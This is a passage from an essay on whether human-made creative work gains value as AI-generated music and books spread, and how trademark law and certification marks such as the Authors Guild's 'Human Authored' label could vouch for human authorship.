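Deezer's listening figures look better for human artists, but they are stronger evidence of how far a platform can steer its listeners than of what those listeners like. Deezer's *AI music has surpassed 50% of new music uploads* (2026) reports that the platform was receiving about 90,000 AI-generated tracks a day by June 2026, more than half of its new uploads at the peak. Michigan Public's *AI music is flooding streaming platforms* (2026) reports that these tracks account for less than 3% of listening, and that most of this listening is fraudulent and probably comes from bots. But Deezer labels AI tracks and keeps them out of its recommendations, and RouteNote relays the company's view that this largely explains the low share.

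Some survey results fit the first part of Burk's sequence, in which the novelty wears off. Wendel reports that the share of streaming users who would listen to a fully AI-generated song at least once out of curiosity fell five percentage points in a year, to 61%. Michigan Public describes research by the data company Luminate that also found declining interest, partly because some people had turned from positive to negative within about six months. About a third of Luminate's respondents were indifferent to AI music, and they are unlikely to pay more to avoid it.

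None of the measured effects is close to what displaced creators would need. The novelist in the earlier example, who lost 60% of the book's buyers to machine-made substitutes, had to charge the rest $1.35 instead of $1 to break even. On the generous assumption that the 6.2% difference in ratings became a 6.2% difference in price, the novelist could charge about $1.06 and break even after losing 48% of the buyers, up from 44%. On the stock-image marketplace, sales of human-made pictures fell by 28%, so sellers would have needed prices about 39% higher to keep their revenue, even if no more customers left.

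Burk predicted that human work would gain value, but he did not predict that the gain would cover what human creators lost. A minority of buyers may also care much more than the average buyer about whether a person made the work. Abel and Johnson think the market may split between buyers who look only at price and buyers who also consider how a work was made. Such a market would suit authors whom readers already know, but it would do little for composers of background music, whose names listeners rarely learn.

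## Can trademark law tell buyers that a person made the work?

Buyers who want human-made work often cannot recognise it, so they depend on what others tell them. In the last main part of his article, Burk looks for legal rights that could make such statements reliable. He thinks patent and copyright are poorly suited to this because they exist to encourage new things, whereas people judge authenticity against something familiar. For example, a French chef's new dish seems authentic if it follows French conventions. Copyright claims have occasionally helped suppress material about public figures such as Howard Hughes and J. D. Salinger, but that use fits badly with a law meant to reward creation.

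Burk expects several other rights to become more important. Publicity rights let celebrities control the commercial use of their names and personas. Geographical indications reserve a name such as Champagne for producers from one region, even if somebody elsewhere can make an identical drink. Laws on traditional knowledge protect a community's established practices, often against industrial competitors. Moral rights let authors insist on credit and object to changes in their work. Most countries grant these rights, but American federal law largely does not. A right to credit would not stop a publisher from putting a person's name on a machine's novel, though, because the machine has no such right. Burk left these for later research and examined only trademark.

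### Qualities that buyers cannot check

Economists sort goods by when a buyer can judge them. Shoppers can judge inspection goods, such as fresh fruit, before they pay. They have to use experience goods, such as cars, before they know whether they are any good. They can't judge credence goods by either inspecting or using them. For example, they can't taste whether a butcher followed kosher rules or how much the grower of fair-trade coffee earned.

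A novel is in most respects an experience good, because readers soon learn whether they enjoy it. Human authorship is a credence quality, because readers can't tell whether a person wrote the book even after finishing it. Burk therefore thought that accurate marks might become essential both for people who want human work and for those who prefer machine-made work.

### A true label and an authentic experience

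The official purpose of trademark law is what Burk calls veracity, the factual truth of a claim about where something came from. The Nike swoosh identifies the source of the shoes but does not guarantee that they are authentic in his sense.

A trademark lets its owner stop impostors from using the name, but it does not stop the owner from selling something that customers consider fake. The rock band Queen has toured without its original singer, Freddie Mercury. The people who control the name authorised the concerts and no one in the audience is confused, yet fans can still argue about whether they are hearing Queen. Similarly, the owner of the Dr Pepper trademark can replace cane sugar with corn syrup and keep the name. The owner has been in a trademark dispute with a franchisee that sold a cane-sugar version.

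Trademark law has a second branch, dilution, that applies even when nobody is confused. If someone sold Nike cat litter, no shopper would think the shoe company made it, but the famous name might lose some of its force or pick up an unpleasant association. Burk thought dilution came closer to authenticity because it deals with how people perceive a brand. However, it protects the link between a mark and its owner, and gives customers no say in what the brand means. He found this lopsided, because customers create much of a brand's meaning. Marketers long ago went beyond describing their products and began selling membership of a community, as Coca-Cola did when it offered to "buy the world a Coke". He thought the courts had stretched a law about confusion to keep up with this marketing.

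Burk drew on the intellectual property scholar Barton Beebe, who argued that trademark law now plays a role similar to the sumptuary laws that once reserved certain clothes for people of high rank. Factories could supply everyone with a handbag as good as a Louis Vuitton, but trademark law reserves the name for people who can afford the real one, which restores a scarcity that technology had removed. Burk expected trademarks to set human-made works apart from identical machine-made ones in the same way. He added that Beebe's account of wealth and status leaves out cheap things that people find authentic, such as White Castle hamburgers. Burk does not mention that human working hours really are limited, so a truthful label would reveal an existing scarcity rather than create an artificial one, as happens with luxury handbags.

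Laura Heymann, who also writes on trademark, argued that the law has little power to impose a particular idea of authenticity and will probably fail if it tries. Burk accepted this and proposed that the law should only keep the facts accurate, so that people can form their own attachments. He imagined a museum visitor who is moved by a Van Gogh and later learns that it is a forgery, and the owner of perfect but counterfeit Levi's. Each has formed a personal attachment based on a false belief about origin. Burk called this harm "reverse dilution" because it threatens the consumer's identity instead of the producer's, and suggested that marks certifying true origin might deter it.

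On this account, trademark law can help establish that a person wrote a song, but listeners decide whether that makes the song worth more. If they don't care, the songwriter would earn nothing extra from even a perfectly reliable label.

Burk offers reverse dilution as a quick example and does not say who could sue or what they would have to prove. This gap is serious because federal trademark law gives its remedies to businesses. In *Lexmark v. Static Control* (2014), the Supreme Court said that a consumer misled into a disappointing purchase cannot sue under the statute's ban on false advertising. A claim for harm to the buyer would have to rely on a new statute or on other consumer protection laws.

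### Marks that vouch for a method

An ordinary trademark is a weak guarantee of human authorship. A publisher's logo shows which company issued a book. If that company replaced its novelists with software, it could keep using the logo, just as Dr Pepper's owner could change the drink's sweetener and keep the name. Only the fear of losing customers would discourage either change.

American law has a better instrument, the certification mark, which its owner lets others use on goods that meet a stated standard. The standard can concern the "mode of manufacture", in the statute's words, or whether union members did the work. The owner must control how others use the mark, may not put it on its own goods, and may not refuse anyone who meets the standard. Kosher and fair-trade symbols commonly work this way. Burk uses both as examples of credence qualities and writes about "certification" throughout,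 but never discusses certification marks as a category. The omission makes his case look weaker than it is. He thought trademark law needed restructuring before it could deal with authenticity, but a suitable kind of mark already existed for the narrower task of certifying that a work had a human author.

He also does not mention *Dastar v. Twentieth Century Fox* (2003), the Supreme Court decision that causes the most trouble for his reliance on "source". Fox had let its copyright in a television series about the Second World War lapse. Dastar copied and edited tapes of the series, then sold them as its own video set without crediting Fox. Fox argued that Dastar had misrepresented the origin of the videos. The Court held that the "origin" of goods means the producer of the physical goods, in this case the videos Dastar sold, and not the author of the content. Otherwise, companies could use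 trademark law to keep control of works whose copyright had expired.

Suppose a publisher prints a machine-written novel and invents a human author for the cover. The publisher produced the book, so under *Dastar* its stated origin is accurate in the trademark sense. Burk's buyer cares most about who or what wrote the book, but the Court excluded authorship from that sense of origin.

False advertising law offers another route, because the same statute forbids advertisements that misrepresent the "nature, characteristics, qualities, or geographic origin" of goods. Labeling a machine-written novel "written entirely by a person" looks like a false statement about a characteristic. But some courts have read *Dastar* broadly. In *Baden Sports v. Molten* (2009), a federal appeals court held that a company's false claim to be the innovator behind a cushioned basketball was not about the ball's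 characteristics. The same court allowed a false advertising claim in *Crocs v. Effervescent* (2024), where false statements that a material was patented allegedly misled buyers about the material itself. A statement that no machine wrote the text seems closer to *Crocs*, because it describes how the text was produced rather than whose idea it was.

A rival author who sued would also have to show that the false statement was likely to influence buyers and that it caused commercial harm. The publisher could cite the experiment in which readers offered practically the same amount for a story whether they thought Jason Brown or ChatGPT had written it. The weak evidence that buyers will pay more for human-made work is therefore a problem for authors who sue, as well as for those who hope to charge more.

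Certification marks avoid much of this difficulty. Anyone who prints a registered mark without permission infringes it, and the owner doesn't have to prove what "origin" means or how much readers care whether a machine wrote the work.

### The labels that authors now use

The Authors Guild, an American writers' organisation, began testing a "Human Authored" mark with its members in January 2025 and opened it to all authors of books published in the United States in March 2026. The trademark application was still pending when the Guild announced the expansion, but its *Human Authored FAQ* now describes the mark as a registered certification mark. Members pay nothing, while other authors pay $10 a title and verify their identity through an outside company. Every author signs a licence promising that a person wrote the text, apart from minor changes such as spelling corrections. Authors can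 normally register up to ten titles a year, and readers can look up every title in a public database.

The Guild does not check the manuscripts, because it knows of no reliable test for AI text. Its chief executive, Mary Rasenberger, expects the fee and paperwork to put off scammers, according to Publishers Weekly's *Authors Guild Opens Human Authored Certification to All U.S. Authors and Publishers* (2026). In *My Concerns About the Authors Guild Human Authored Certification*, Jane Friedman, who reports on the publishing business, worries more about established authors who are not entirely honest. She had talked to small presses that run AI detectors on their authors' work, and her hunch was that a quarter to a half of books, especially nonfiction, would soon contain some AI-generated or AI-assisted text. She called certification without independent checks "not meaningful" and saw no evidence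 that the mark made books more valuable to readers.

Rasenberger replied that much of the economy relies on promises backed by penalties, and that few authors would risk liability for breach of contract, trademark infringement and probably consumer fraud. This is a fair answer as long as the Guild can afford to enforce the promises. She estimates that a lawsuit costs at least six figures, and the Guild has no litigation fund. At $10 a title, it would need fees from 10,000 titles to pay for one $100,000 case.

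More than 3,000 authors had certified 5,000 titles by March 2026. Publishers Weekly's *Book Output Topped 4 Million in 2025* (2026) reports that American publishers and self-publishing authors issued over four million books with ISBNs, the trade's identification numbers, in 2025. The comparison is rough, since the Guild also certifies older books and each format of a book needs its own ISBN. Still, so few titles are certified that readers can't conclude anything from a missing mark. One author quoted by Friedman feared that bookshop customers would nonetheless assume that a machine wrote every unmarked book.

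Britain's Society of Authors launched its own Human Authored scheme in March 2026. Dillon (2026) reports in *Human Authored* that by September over 1,400 authors had joined and registered more than 2,000 books. Canada followed in November with a programme that relies on the author's legal declaration, according to the Writers' Union of Canada's *Frequently Asked Questions*. Both schemes are for members only.

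The three organisations cooperate, but their standards differ. Canadian authors may use AI for brainstorming and outlining. The Authors Guild accepts this only "at a very high level" and says that using AI to develop characters and plot goes against the spirit of its mark, even if the book contains none of the AI's words. The meaning of "Human Authored" can therefore vary slightly depending on where a book was published.

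Other schemes check more than the author's word. Books By People, a British company, certifies titles through their publishers after reviewing accounts of how the book came about and the history of the manuscript. Its *Defending Organic Literature in an AI World* says the UK's Intellectual Property Office has approved its regulations. Verify My Writing, which Friedman describes, awards a seal to texts that an AI detector scores at least 95 out of 100 for human writing. Both approaches give buyers more evidence than a signature does, but drafts can be faked and detectors make mistakes. The Authors Guild's *AI Best Practices for Publishers* reports that publishers have cancelled several books over suspected AI text, and that many authors fear false accusations.

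Advertisers have made similar claims without a certifier. Currier's copyright blog lists a *Wall Street Journal* report of 6 April 2026 on brands that adopted "No AI" disclaimers to stand out. If only the company vouches for its disclaimer, buyers have no outside body to consult, and false advertising law is the legal check on a lie.

### Hiding the machine

Human-made labels are voluntary, so they don't stop other sellers from staying silent about their use of AI. Noti-Victor (2025), in *Regulating Hidden AI Authorship*, identifies two financial reasons for silence. First, audiences may think less of work they know a machine made. In 2023, viewers objected when the director of Marvel's series *Secret Invasion* revealed that AI had generated the opening credits, and the studio then insisted that AI was only one of its artists' tools. Second, a studio that admits to using AI may also be admitting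 that copyright doesn't protect the result, which would leave anyone free to copy it.

This second reason connects Burk's forecast to the authorship question he set aside. Because the law denies copyright to machine-made work, people have an incentive to say a person made it, which makes honest labels harder to obtain. Noti-Victor acknowledges that the law has never required creators to reveal how they work, and that a reader cannot sue over a hidden ghostwriter. He thinks hidden AI is different because art is partly a conversation between people, and readers need to know whether a person is on the other side.

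Burk's remedies include certification and action by the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, which does not need a rival author to bring the case. He also proposes using the doctrine of copyright misuse, under which a court could refuse to enforce any of the copyright in a work, including the human parts, if the owner had falsely claimed the machine's parts. That would penalise false claims without new legislation, but misuse is mainly a defence, so it would matter only to owners who try to enforce their copyright.

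In *The AI Authorship Distraction*, Zachary Cooper, a legal scholar and experimental musician, doubts that disclosing AI use would tell anyone much. He points out that ordinary music and image software now includes AI tools. A musician might use one in a way that barely affects a song, or to generate the whole thing, and a bare statement that AI was involved covers both. He compares it to a label reading "software used here". He also argues that nobody can reliably audit how a work was made in enough detail to tell these cases apart, and that artists themselves may not remember.

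Cooper is writing about copyright law, which he thinks should stop treating otherwise identical works differently based on whether AI helped make them. His first objection is weaker against certification because, although "AI used" is vague, "no more than a trifling amount of AI-generated text" is a definite promise that a court could apply to many books. His objection about auditing applies fully, because often only the author knows whether the promise is true.

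Laws on AI labelling take the reverse approach and require marks on the machine's output. The European Union's AI Act requires providers to mark generated content in a form that software can read, but the mark need not be visible on a book cover. Dillon wrote in September 2026 that the Act's labelling duty was in force. The Act separately requires disclosure of AI-generated text that informs the public on matters of public interest, which does not include an ordinary novel. In the United States, Rasenberger told Friedman in March 2026 that Congress had not acted, and that Amazon made publishers declare AI content but did not show the declarations to shoppers. The Society of Authors has complained of similar inaction by the British government.

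### Who benefits from verified origin?

Vincent Joralemon's *The OnlyFans Economy* (2026) describes a shift much like the one Burk predicted, from rewarding creation to verifying its source. Its introduction cites Lemley and Samuelson on copyright but not Burk. Joralemon's main example is OnlyFans, a platform where people sell adult content to fans. OnlyFans paid its creators more than $5.8 billion in 2024, although AI-generated pornography was already flooding the internet. Joralemon argues that customers pay to know they are dealing with a particular, verified person.

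This is better evidence for Burk than most of the experiments, because the customers spend a lot of their own money. But they are buying contact with someone they chose, so their spending does not show that anyone would pay more for background music just because an unnamed person composed it.

Joralemon says that the business depends on verified identity, technical barriers that keep the content on the platform, and aggressive copyright enforcement against leaked copies. The need for copyright enforcement complicates Burk's forecast. Fans have less reason to pay if free copies of a verified creator's videos spread, so a market in authenticity may still need copyright to protect its income.

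In Joralemon's view, this system favours companies and creators who already have famous names, lawyers and money to build platforms. The $10 certification mark is a partial counterexample, because an unknown novelist can afford it. But the mark only certifies that a human wrote the book, while a well-known author's name also identifies the writer.

Joralemon proposes that the Library of Congress act as a public "digital notary" to keep private companies from charging everyone else for proof of origin. The notary could confirm who signed a work and make that information available to unknown authors as well as famous ones, but it would have more difficulty confirming that the signer wrote it. The Copyright Office, already part of the Library, asks applicants to disclose AI-generated material and relies largely on their honesty.
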